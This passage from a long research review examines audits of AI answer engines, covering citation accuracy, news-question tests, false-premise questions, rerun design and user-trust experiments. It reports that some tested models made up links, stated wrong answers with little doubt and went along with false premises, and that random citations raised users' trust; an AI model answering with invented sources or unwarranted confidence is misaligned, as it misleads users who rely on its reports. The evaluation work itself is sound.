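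The conference version of *DeepTRACE* repeats the 97.5% in its introduction. Venkit and colleagues also say in the paper that they interpret the results "descriptively" and don't treat the judge's output as ground truth. That caution about the labels is sensible, but the arithmetic problem would remain even if the judge labeled everything correctly. Someone needs to count how many statements in the saved Perplexity reports have a source that supports them.

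## Repeating the audit on today's answer engines

Because the participants were complaining about the products of 2024, and the newer scores stop at August 2025, a rerun would need a different list of products. Other groups have tested several of the likely candidates, so a new audit can concentrate on the failure modes that nobody has looked at since.

### What became of the three products

By 2025 You.com had largely left consumer search, the market in which Venkit and colleagues tested it, to sell search tools to businesses. In July 2026 it updated its Research API, which lets other companies' programs request researched answers, according to Futurum Group's *You.com Enhances Research API with Frontier Tier for Superior Accuracy*. An audit of everyday searching can leave YouChat out, but a company that buys the API might want to run the same metrics on it.

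Perplexity and Copilot still write answers with citations, and *Synthetic Sources?*, from May 2026, covers both. Keeping them in a rerun would give the only direct comparison with the 2024 results. But so much about them has changed that a better score wouldn't show which change was responsible.

### What people use now

Most people now meet AI answers in Google or ChatGPT. These are the companies' own figures for 2026, as collected in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*:

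| Product | Users | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | More than 2.5 billion | Monthly, June |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly, September |
| Google AI Mode | More than 1 billion | Monthly, June |
| Gemini app | More than 1 billion | Monthly, August |

These figures can't be used to rank the products. A weekly count leaves out people who use ChatGPT only once or twice a month, and Google doesn't disclose how many people use both AI Overviews and AI Mode. The ChatGPT figure also includes people who use it for writing or coding and never search with it.

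In a Pew survey from February 2026, 6% of US adults reported using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini. Claude still ranked third in the world among AI chatbot and tools websites in September, according to the web analytics company Similarweb. Neither Perplexity nor Copilot made the top three.

AI Mode searches differently from the 2024 products. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Gemini model that splits one query into many related searches and writes a single answer from the results. Users can then ask follow-up questions in the same session. AI Mode handled 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). The average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

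Google has also combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into what its chief executive calls "one seamless Search experience" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*), so an auditor has to record which of the two produced each answer.

### Six chatbots and 2,100 news questions

The most thorough recent test, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), covers models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. For 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected the top stories from six regional BBC News services. Each day they had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 multiple-choice questions per region about details such as a figure, a date or a quotation, with five options each. Six models with web search answered all 2,100 questions.

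The team also ran a smaller test on four of the models, using 100 questions that each had a false premise. The last column shows how often each model cited at least one source in the main test, where the prompt included an instruction to cite any sources used.

| Model | Correct | Correct despite a false premise | Noticed the false premise | Cited a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested | 98.3% |
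| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 86.2% |

On the US and Canadian questions, the models got 51% to 61% right with search off and 89% to 97% with it on. This is good evidence that retrieval helps with recent facts, though it doesn't prevent every error.

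The multiple-choice format overstates the models' accuracy, because a reader of a real answer has no list of options to choose from. When Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions both ways on one day in April, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 70% without them. Three language models graded the open answers and nearly always agreed, but nobody checked their grades against human ones. An error rate of about three in ten is probably closer to what users of these six models would have seen.

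The results describe the models as they were in February, and some will be out of date. By July, Google had released Gemini 3.6 Flash and was training Gemini 4.

### A wrong answer from the wrong page

The Stanford team sorted all 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. The last column in this table is an estimate of how AEE would treat each kind of error in an ordinary cited answer.

| What went wrong | Share of errors | Would AEE's metrics show it? |
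|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing useful | 38.8% | Often, since no page supports the answer |
| The model answered from a related source with different facts | 32.7% | No, since that source does support the answer |
| The answer was malformed and couldn't be scored | 9.2% | Does not apply |
| The model overrode what the source said | 8.2% | Usually |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, group or place | 4.5% | Usually |
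| The model misread the right source | 3.3% | Usually |
| The model confused dates or gave old information | 1.8% | Not if an old page supports it |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% | Depends on how the judge treats partial support |

The second row matters most for a rerun. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a model found an English-language industry page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. AEE would score that answer as supported and its citation as accurate. About a third of the errors in this test are like this, so a rerun that uses only the eight metrics would miss them.

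Such an answer isn't always clearly wrong. Two pages can give different figures because they cover different years or count different people. Suzgun and colleagues scored each answer against the article behind the question, which is fair for a question about that article's details. A user who asked the same question without reading the article might find the English page's figure just as useful.

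The shares also depend heavily on two OpenAI models. Judging by the accuracy rates, GPT-4o-mini made about 650 of the 1,497 errors and GPT-5 about 315, which together is nearly two thirds. A breakdown for Gemini or Grok alone could look quite different. Gemini 3 Pro overrode its sources in 21.2% of its errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models.

The classification is also somewhat noisy, because three language models chose each category by majority vote. In the 141 cases where all three disagreed, a fixed order of priority decided the category.

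The choice of the BBC may have helped Grok. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its pages without permission. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, the two Gemini models in 4.1% and 6.9%, GPT-5 almost never, and Claude never. A model could get credit for finding the fact anywhere, but a question about an article is easier to answer with access to that article.

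The 16 failure modes don't include wrong answers, so most of this test covers something the original audit didn't. The citation rates are relevant to missing citations (C.III), since between 2% and 15% of responses had no source. They are a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources in nearly every response but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and ranked third. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant correlation between citation rate and accuracy, although with only six models a correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to be significant.

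### Questions that contain a mistake

For the false-premise test, the researchers changed one fact in a real story. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. One answer option used the article's description of the nine people who died. Each question also had a sixth option, that there wasn't enough information to answer.

GPT-5 answered 19% of the questions correctly, about the same as random guessing, and accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude detected most of the false premises but often still chose a wrong option. Grok detected fewer but scored higher, because its search often found the right facts anyway.

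This is the best recent evidence on whether engines go along with a question's framing, which is the problem behind one-sided answers (A.II). It also bears on the minor finding that engines answer questions that have no answer. However, an engine might correct the false fact in the avalanche question and still give a one-sided answer to "Why should zoos exist?", which contains no false fact.

The test may make GPT-5 look worse than it would seem to a user. In another question, the researchers kept a correct figure, 53%, but credited it to the wrong organization, and choosing 53% counted as a failure. In a written answer, the user would at least have got the right number along with the wrong name. Suzgun and colleagues treat the results as suggestive because the test used 100 questions in English over four days.

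### Finding the article behind an excerpt

In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published the study mentioned earlier. The researchers gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from a news article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. In *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, Nolan (2025) reports error rates of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3.

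In 200 responses, ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times, and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only one of the eight tools that declined more questions than it answered. The tools also made up links, and a licensing deal with a publisher didn't guarantee that a tool would cite that publisher correctly.

This test is relevant to misattribution (C.I) and overconfident language (A.III). It measures an unusual kind of misattribution, though, because the tools had to find the origin of a text they were given. An answer engine normally has to cite a page it has already retrieved, and a tool could do that well even if it failed this test.

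### Why the error rates don't line up

Grok got 94% of answers wrong in the Tow Center's test and 95% right in Stanford's, less than a year later. Part of that change may be real progress, since Grok 4 is a newer model, but the tasks also differed. The Tow Center required one particular article, while Suzgun and colleagues accepted the right fact from any source and offered it as one of five options.

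The same problem affects most comparisons between audits:

| Test | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, 2025 | The tool identifies a news article wrongly | More than 60% of answers |
| Stanford, 2026, multiple choice | The model picks the wrong option | 12% of answers |
| Stanford, 2026, open answers | The answer doesn't match the article | About 30% of answers |
| SourceCheckup, 2025 | A medical statement lacks adequate support from its sources | 30–50% of statements |
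| Salesforce preprint, 2024 | No listed source supports a relevant statement | 23–32% of statements |
| Goo and colleagues, 2026 | A cited source doesn't support a scientific claim | 3–18% of citations, depending on the checker |
| Reference hallucination study, 2026 | The cited web address is made up | 3–13% of addresses |

The SourceCheckup range comes from Suzgun and colleagues, who cite the study as evidence that citations often fail even in medicine. The range looks worse than the Salesforce scores from a year earlier, but engines may not have got worse. Medical statements are harder to support than statements about zoos, and the two teams used different judges.

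An answer can be wrong and still have a perfect citation, as the one about Indian sailors would, or be correct and have a broken link. An engine could therefore do well on the Stanford test and badly on AEE, or the reverse, without either result being a mistake. Only tests that count the same thing in the same way can show a trend, and no group has yet published two rounds of the same audit with the same judge and clearly dated answers.

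The evidence is weakest for deep research agents. The *DeepTRACE* scores contradict one another, and the 2026 studies of long reports mostly tested the judge models or the links. Those studies show that made-up web addresses still occur and that experts often disagree with a judge model about whether a source supports a statement. They don't give a reliable rate of unsupported statements for any current product.

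### Which failure modes other groups have tested

News has received most of the attention. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study of news answers in October 2025, after the Tow Center's test and before Stanford's. None of the three used expertise queries, whose answers the Salesforce participants could judge best.

This table combines these audits with the more specialized studies from earlier sections:

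| Failure mode | Newest relevant evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| A.I Too little detail | Word counts, but no users' opinions | Not retested |
| A.II One-sided answers | More than half of debate answers in all six newer systems in *DeepTRACE*; false premises in 2026 | Persists |
| A.III Overconfident language | Little doubt expressed in the Tow Center's test, March 2025; low rates in *DeepTRACE*, August 2025 | Unclear |
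| A.IV Simplistic writing | None | Not retested |
| C.I Misattribution | Made-up addresses and unsupported citations in 2026 | Persists |
| C.II Cherry-picking | Lai and colleagues' test with supplied articles, 2026 | Persists in models |
| C.III Missing citations | Whole answers without a citation in 2026 | Persists |
| C.IV Unexplained choice of sources | Source lists differ between engines, but nobody asked users | Not retested |
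| S.I Too few sources | Averages of 7 to 15 per answer, up from 3 | Smaller |
| S.II Listed sources never cited | Gone from Perplexity, nearly total in ChatGPT | Depends on the product |
| S.III Sources of the wrong type | AI-written and malicious pages in 2026 | Persists |
| S.IV Duplicate content | Copied news articles in 2025, but no count per answer | Not retested |
| U.I No choice of sources | None | Not retested |
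| U.II No clarifying questions | None | Not retested |
| U.III Extra work to verify | Click counts, but no timings | Not retested |
| U.IV Unfamiliar citation formats | None | Not retested |

Half of the sixteen failure modes, including all four interface problems, have had no proper retest. This is partly because only people can report that an answer is shallow or a citation confusing, whereas researchers can test links with a script.

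The evidence for "persists" varies in quality. For missing citations, *Synthetic Sources?* found that 252 of 2,848 answers (8.8%) had no citation. This is a clear failure, but participants most often described an important sentence without a link in an otherwise cited answer. No recent audit has counted those sentences.

The evidence on cherry-picking comes from models that were given a fixed set of articles, so it may not match how a product with its own search behaves. The 2025 evidence on overconfidence is mixed. The tools the Tow Center tested rarely expressed doubt in March, but in *DeepTRACE*'s August scores, none of the six newer systems gave overconfident answers to more than 20% of debate queries. That metric doesn't count overconfidence in balanced answers.

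Only one failure mode has clearly become less common, and only when measured by the number of links. Newer engines cite several times as many sources as those of 2024, but nobody has measured how often an answer's main claim still rests on a single page.

Bad sources may have become more dangerous. In June 2026 the security company Netcraft sent nearly 3,000 queries for companies' web pages to four answer engines. According to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, some of the links led to live sites that attackers controlled. In its 2025 test, most of the bad links led to unclaimed addresses or placeholder pages. Netcraft sells protection against such attacks, but its finding is easy to check. None of AEE's metrics would detect these links.

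Publishers' choices also affect source quality. EconoTimes reports that by 31 August, Google had given website owners worldwide a way to keep their pages out of its AI search answers. If reputable sites opt out, the answers will depend more on the sites that remain.

### Choosing products and questions

A rerun for ordinary users should cover AI Overviews, AI Mode, ChatGPT with search and Claude with search, plus Perplexity and Copilot for comparison with 2024. The auditor should test the free default mode of each, which most people see, and treat any deep research mode as a separate product to avoid repeating the confusion over Copilot's Think Deeper.

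A repeat audit needs new questions as well as the original 303. The originals have been public since 2024, so an engine could find them, along with discussion of their answers. They are also short, whereas AI Mode queries are about three times longer than traditional ones, according to Kanchwala in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

A set of 200 questions could look like this:

- **80 original questions,** half debate and half expertise, for comparison with the old scores.
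- **40 new debate questions,** in 20 pairs that ask for opposite sides of the same issue.
- **40 new expertise questions,** written at realistic length by people in the field, who also write down the facts a good answer must contain.
- **40 trap questions,** of which 20 have a false premise or no answer and 20 look similar but can be answered.

The experts' lists of facts would let the auditor measure missing detail and wrong answers, neither of which AEE covers.

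*Synthetic Sources?* treated every query as a new conversation, as AEE does, so we know little about whether citations are still reliable by the third question. A repeat audit should test follow-up questions on a small, separate set, because asking a follow-up to all 200 questions would double the number of answers to score.

Comparing old and new scores also requires using the same judge for both, so the auditor should run the new judge on the saved 2024 answers too. This works only if the released data includes the text of the pages those answers cited, because the live pages may have changed or disappeared.

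### Capturing the answers

Collecting answers through an API is easier, but users don't see API answers. *Synthetic Sources?* cites earlier research that found differences between API and website answers, so its script typed each query into the product's website, waited until the answer stopped changing, and opened the list of sources. For ChatGPT, the script also had to turn on web search. The Stanford team used APIs, and Gemini's API returned redirect links that hid the page's address.

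For each answer, the script should save:

- the date, time, country and account type
- the product, the mode and any model name on the page
- the full answer, with its citations and source list
- a screenshot
- the text of every listed page, fetched the same day

A repeat audit should also record when no answer appears. Google shows an AI Overview for only about half of ordinary queries, and leaving out the others without saying so would hide how often people see one.

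Pages that won't load are likely to be a bigger problem than in 2024. *Synthetic Sources?* could not extract text from 27.1% of the cited addresses, partly because some led to PDFs or images. Venkit and colleagues could not get text from about 15%. A rerun needs a tool that can read PDFs, and someone has to open a sample of the remaining failures by hand.

The auditor should put each question to every engine on the same day, as in the Stanford test, because an engine queried later might have access to newer pages. The auditor should also shuffle the questions. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) found that estimates from one engine didn't settle steadily as the number of queries grew, and suspects the cause was similar queries bunched together in the sequence.

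### How often to repeat each question

The same question can get a different answer minutes later. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) used 215 prompts that ask ChatGPT and Claude to recommend products. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of brands on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of six brands with four in common would score 4/8, or 0.50. Repeats of the same prompt had an overlap between 0.50 and 0.61. The overlap between ChatGPT and Claude was 0.35, so a good part of the apparent difference between the two was ordinary variation between runs.

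Sielinski, who works for a company in this field, found similar variation in the sources that engines cite. In 200 queries about running gear, one website received about 9.5% of OpenAI's SearchGPT citations and another about 6.0%. The 95% intervals overlap (5.5% to 12.5% and 4.0% to 8.0%), so the order could be due to chance. He also sent the queries every ten minutes and checked whether the text of the cited pages had changed. The pages were mostly stable, so most of the variation came from the engines.

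Repeats are useful, but new questions are worth more. If B is the variance between questions and W is the variance between runs of the same question, the standard error of an average score over n questions with k runs each is:

√((B + W/k) / n)

Suppose half of all answers fail a yes-or-no check, and the variance splits evenly, so B and W are both 0.125:

| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
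| 200 questions, one run | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 questions, three runs | 600 | 2.9 points |
| 600 questions, one run | 600 | 2.0 points |

Tripling the questions reduces the error much more than tripling the runs, though both produce the same number of answers. But with a single run, the auditor can't tell an engine that always fails on a third of the questions from one that fails a third of the time on every question. A user could avoid the first engine's weak subjects but couldn't predict the second's failures. Running each question three times, on different days, is a reasonable compromise.

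### How many judgments this takes

Six engines, 200 questions and three runs give 3,600 answers, or slightly fewer because AI Overviews won't always appear. *Synthetic Sources?* found about nine citations per cited answer, so nine sources is a reasonable guess. Twenty statements per answer is a little above the 2024 averages and well below GPT-5's in 2025. Each answer then has 180 pairs of a statement and a source:

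3,600 × 180 = 648,000 support judgments

This is about eight times the number in the preprint, and most of it is unnecessary. Citation Accuracy needs only the pairs that the answer itself links, perhaps 12 per answer. The auditor can check all 180 pairs in the first run and only the cited pairs in the other two:

1,200 × 180 + 2,400 × 12 = 244,800 support judgments

The metrics that need every pair, such as Unsupported Statements, would then come from the first run alone. The other labels add only 6,480 calls in total. Relevance takes one call per answer, and stance and confidence take one each per answer to the 80 debate questions.

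Giving the judge one page and all 20 statements at once would cut the first run from 216,000 calls to 10,800. But a judge that does well on single statements may make more mistakes with twenty, so the auditor should validate whichever version they use.

Validating the judge by the method described earlier would take 2,400 human labels for six engines and cost about $5,000. The separate sample for Unsupported Statements would add $7,500, assuming two people check each of 100 statements per engine and each check takes 15 minutes.

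Even with this design's 80 debate questions, a gap of less than about 13 points between two engines on a debate metric could be due to chance, under the same assumptions as in the table. Comparing the engines question by question would shrink that margin. An auditor who cares mainly about one-sided answers should replace some expertise questions with debate questions.

### Testing the interface with people

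Auditing the untested half of the list requires participants. Seven people per engine, as in 2024, is too few to find the less common problems. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 52% for seven people and 88% for 20.

If sixty people each try two of the six engines, each engine will have 20 testers. At least half should work outside research, since the original study had few people who never use citations at work. Some should use a phone. At $60 per person, the amount paid in 2024, this part would cost $3,600.

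Participants could do the interface tests described earlier with each engine. They would do a timed fact check, trace a marked sentence to its source, tell the engine to leave out a source, and ask an ambiguous question, ideally one from their own life. Half of them should do the fact check with ordinary search first, and the researcher should record every tab participants open.

Participants should also bring a question from their own work and rate the answer's detail and analysis before learning which failures the study covers. In 2024, every participant complained about missing detail. Ratings from everyone, including satisfied participants, would show how much the missing detail bothers them.

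## Choosing what to fix

Venkit and colleagues turned the complaints into 16 design recommendations for companies that build answer engines. These don't correspond one to one with the 16 failure modes. Cherry-picking (C.II), which 19 of 21 participants raised, has no recommendation, while listing sources that the answer never cites (S.II) has two.

Two labels in their table are also wrong. The table lists extra verification work as U.II instead of U.III, and lack of human input as U.I instead of U.II. Venkit and colleagues repeat both errors in the FAccT paper.

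More seriously, the descriptions in the appendix often address a different failure from the one paired with the recommendation in the paper's table. For example, the table pairs "Provide objective detail to claims" with overconfident language, but the description is about adding figures and percentages, which would fix missing detail. The table in this section groups the recommendations by what a company would have to change, with the two wrong labels corrected. Its last column is a judgment based on the descriptions.

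| Change | Recommendation | Failure in the paper's table | Failure the description fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Prefer expert sources | Wrong source types (S.III) | Same |
| Retrieval | Present only necessary sources | Duplicates (S.IV) | Uncited sources (S.II) |
| Generation | Give balanced answers | One-sided answers (A.II) | Same |
| Generation | Add objective detail | Overconfidence (A.III) | Too little detail (A.I) |
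| Generation | Cut filler | Simplistic writing (A.IV) | Same |
| Generation | Give no answer when there is none | No human input (U.II) | Forced answers (a minor finding) |
| Citation check | Avoid unsupported citations | Missing citations (C.III) | Same |
| Citation check | Double-check for misattribution | Misattribution (C.I) | Same |
| Citation check | Cite all relevant sources | Unexplained choice (C.IV) | Too few sources (S.I) |
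| Citation check | Match listed and cited sources | Uncited sources (S.II) | Same |
| Citation check | Separate source content from model content | Uncited sources (S.II) | Missing citations (C.III) |
| Interface | Explain why the engine used each source | Too little detail (A.I) | Unexplained choice (C.IV) |
| Interface | Show each source's type | Too few sources (S.I) | Wrong source types (S.III) |
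| Interface | Accept feedback on sources and text | No choice of sources (U.I) | Same |
| Interface | Make citations interactive | Unfamiliar formats (U.IV) | Same |
| Interface | Mark exactly what each citation covers | Extra work to verify (U.III) | Same |

On this reading, four failures have no recommendation: overconfident language, cherry-picking, duplicate content and not asking what the user meant. The last omission is odd because participants had suggested the fix.

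### Retrieval: better pages, fewer copies

A search engine ranks pages mainly by how well they match the query. The answer engine could favor expert sources by reranking the results by who wrote them before passing them to the model. Venkit and colleagues give the example of putting the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first for COVID-19 updates.

The same step could remove irrelevant pages and group near-identical ones, which would fix duplicate content and leave room for other sources. In the Elmford street light example, eight pages would become three. This step is worth doing early because the model can't cite a good page that the search never returned.

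### Generation: three conflicts

A company can change how the model writes by changing the prompt or training the model further. To make answers more balanced, the engine could also search for the reverse of the question, so that the model has material on both sides. But a company can take any of the generation recommendations too far.

Asking for more detail can conflict with asking for less filler, because detail usually makes an answer longer. If 30% of an engine's relevant statements are unsupported, an answer with ten relevant statements has three unsupported ones and an answer with 20 has six, although both score 30%. The reader of the longer answer also has twice as much to check. Detail should therefore replace filler. The model can put the figure and its conditions in the sentence that answers the question, and drop the introduction and closing summary.

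Venkit and colleagues want neutral, balanced answers to any question that is "potentially leading or biased." Taken literally, that includes "Why should children get the measles vaccine?", where giving both sides equal space would misrepresent the evidence. A better rule is to answer the question first, then give the strongest opposing points as much space as the evidence for them deserves. Those points might take up a third of an answer about zoos, but only a sentence about rare side effects in an answer about the vaccine.

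**Refusing and being useful.** An engine that refuses whenever the evidence is thin will make fewer mistakes, but it will also withhold many correct answers. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering is better than refusing when:

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the engine should answer whenever it's more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might for a drug dose, the threshold is 95%. With a single threshold for every question, the engine would refuse too many movie trivia questions or guess at too many drug doses.

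The hard part is estimating p, since a model that sounds certain about everything may not have a good estimate. Companies have made very different choices about when to decline. In the Tow Center's test, Copilot often declined to answer and ChatGPT never did. A partial answer is often better than a full answer or a refusal, as it would have been for P7's question about three topics that no paper had combined.

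### Wrong citations still raise trust

Two experiments suggest that citations make people trust an answer whether or not the citations are any good.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed text from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The text answered nine preset questions, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime. Some people saw it with reference links, which could be valid, broken or invented. Links increased people's trust in the text and their willingness to share it, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. Links clearly raised trust on only three of the nine topics, including inflation.

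In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, either to relevant pages or to random ones taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and checking meant hovering over the citation number to see the web address. When they checked random citations, they gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations. The difference wasn't significant, so random citations didn't measurably raise trust once people checked them. But participants weren't randomly assigned to check citations, and those who already doubted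 an answer may have been more likely to do so.

The order of the fixes matters because a company that adds citations or makes them more prominent before making them accurate will probably increase trust in answers that don't deserve it.

### Checking citations after the model has written the answer

An engine can check its citations before the user sees the answer by using a second model to compare each statement with the page it cites. If the page doesn't support the statement, the engine can look for a listed page that does. If there isn't one, it can remove the statement or mark it as unsupported. This addresses misattribution and missing citations without retraining the model that writes the answers.

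Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, tested a version with three stages:

1. A model writes a first answer from all the retrieved documents, and another model checks whether the documents support its claims.
2. The system selects the useful evidence from each document.
3. The model rewrites the answer using the first draft and the selected evidence.

Across five open models and four datasets, this significantly improved the citations without making the answers less correct.

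A cheaper approach is to leave the text alone and correct only the links. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (*CiteFix*, 2025) did this at Amazon and report a 15.46% relative improvement in their system's overall accuracy metrics, with little extra delay or cost. That would raise a score of 65% to about 75%, so many errors could remain.

The checker makes mistakes too. Suppose an engine writes 100 citations and 66 are right, about the rate for Bing Chat in 2024. A checker that correctly judges 81% of the right citations and 81% of the wrong ones would keep about 53 right citations and six wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 66% to 89%, but the engine would lose about 13 right citations.

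Measuring the improvement also requires a different judge or human raters. If the judge that filtered the citations also scored them, it would approve nearly every one it had kept, and the engine would score close to 100% however bad those citations were.

### How more citations can make the scores worse

The earlier worked example had seven citations, four of them correct, and ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it. These are some ways to change that answer:

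| Change | Citation Accuracy | Citation Thoroughness | Unsupported Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/7 (57%) | 4/10 (40%) | 1/6 |
| Add five citations, two of them correct | 6/12 (50%) | 6/10 (60%) | 1/6 |
| Cite every source after every statement | 10/35 (29%) | 10/10 (100%) | 1/6 |
| Delete the three wrong citations | 4/4 (100%) | 4/10 (40%) | 1/6 |
| Delete statement 3 and correct the link for statement 6 | 5/5 (100%) | 5/10 (50%) | 0/5 |

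Adding citations lowers accuracy whenever the new ones are right less often than the old ones. Deleting the wrong citations makes accuracy perfect but leaves statement 3 in the answer without support. Only the last change helps the reader with both problems, so a company shouldn't try to improve only one metric.

The recommendation to cite all relevant sources also conflicts with the one to present only necessary sources. Suppose four listed pages support a claim. Citing all four gives a Citation Thoroughness of 4/4 but a Source Necessity of 1/4. If the engine lists and cites only one, it scores 1/1 on both, because AEE counts only listed pages. An engine can therefore get the best scores by showing very few sources, even though participants complained about seeing too few.

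A sensible compromise is to cite two sources with independent origins for the most important claim and one source for each other claim, and to group any copies under a single citation number. This would score lower on AEE's Source Necessity metric, but the reader would be better off.

### Showing the passage instead of the page

Venkit and colleagues suggest showing which part of a source contains the cited information. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They asked 162 people to judge whether an AI tool had extracted facts correctly from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the tool's answers were wrong. Each person could check the answers against the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a language model's explanation.

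| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates calculated from the rows above them. If h is the share of right answers that people accepted and w is the share of wrong answers they caught, then the share of correct judgments is 0.7h + 0.3w and the share of accepted answers is 0.7h + 0.3(1 − w). Solving these two equations for each group gives the estimates.

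The three groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. People with paragraphs worked faster than people with the full article and caught about as many errors, though they rejected more correct answers. People with AI explanations were the fastest but missed more than half the errors.

The explanations may have done unusually badly because of the prompt. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. A model prompted to find errors might have helped more.

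For answers that combined several facts, people given the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over people given paragraphs wasn't significant. Readers of a short passage also can't spot cherry-picking if the important caveat is elsewhere on the page. An engine should therefore show the passage and keep the link to the full source.

### Do hover citations help?

Venkit and colleagues recommend hover citations like Copilot's, but the experimental evidence for them is mixed.

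He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people use a chatbot to research a contested topic and write a short essay. One group saw no sources, and the others saw them in one of four layouts:

| Layout | Hovers per person | Clicks per person |
|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Card that appears on hovering | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| List below each answer | 26.7 | Not given in the text |
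| Sidebar next to the citations | 24.0 | Not given in the text |

Hover cards led to the fewest clicks of any layout. The card showed the page's title, website and a short extract, which may have told people enough, or people may have glanced at it instead of checking properly. The high hover counts for the list and sidebar aren't good evidence of reading, because those cards were always on screen and cursors would often have passed over them.

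The sidebar also led people who used it to agree more with the position they were researching. A layout that makes evidence more visible may also make the answer more persuasive, which is good only if the evidence is sound.

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), a later experiment with 372 people, found that hover cards made it easy to check sources while writing. But when answers had many citations, people with the sidebar wrote essays that an automated assessment scored higher for critical thinking. All participants had to cite at least four sources, so they had more reason to look at them than most users do. A hover card is probably enough for a quick factual question, while the sidebar seems more useful for a long report.

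### Clarifying questions make people check less

Asking users what they meant would fix a real problem, but it may have a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. For half of the people, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, such as installing a lock within a week.

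| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The people who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also accepted more answers, which was partly reasonable because their answers did match their preferences. But they accepted more faulty answers too, especially when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for other faults). Being asked about something seems to have made people assume the assistant had got it right.

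In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed an answer that broke a requirement and only one noticed an answer that contradicted its source, although people could spot both errors by rereading the task. Contradicting a source is the error that matters most for answer engines, and their users might miss it even more often.

Engines still have good reason to ask questions. For example, an engine needs the user's country to give the right tax deadline. After asking, it could also list each of the user's requirements next to the evidence that the answer meets it, so people have something specific to check.

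*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. A company may therefore have to prompt or train its model to ask.

### Marking uncertainty

None of the 16 recommendations is to use more cautious language. The closest is Venkit and colleagues' suggestion to use color or disclaimers to show which statements the model wrote from memory and which it found in a source.

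Li and Aral tested a similar idea by highlighting text according to the model's confidence. Some people saw orange highlights on low-confidence passages only, while others also saw green highlights on high-confidence passages. Both versions reduced trust and willingness to share, and the orange-only version reduced them more.

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because nobody saw green highlighting without orange. Lower trust is also the right response to a doubtful statement, and the experiment measured people's trust in the answer as a whole, not whether they became better at telling good statements from bad ones.

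The result suggests why companies might avoid this fix. An engine that shows where its answers are uncertain could look less reliable than an equally accurate competitor that doesn't.

### What products have adopted

Some of the recommendations have reached products:

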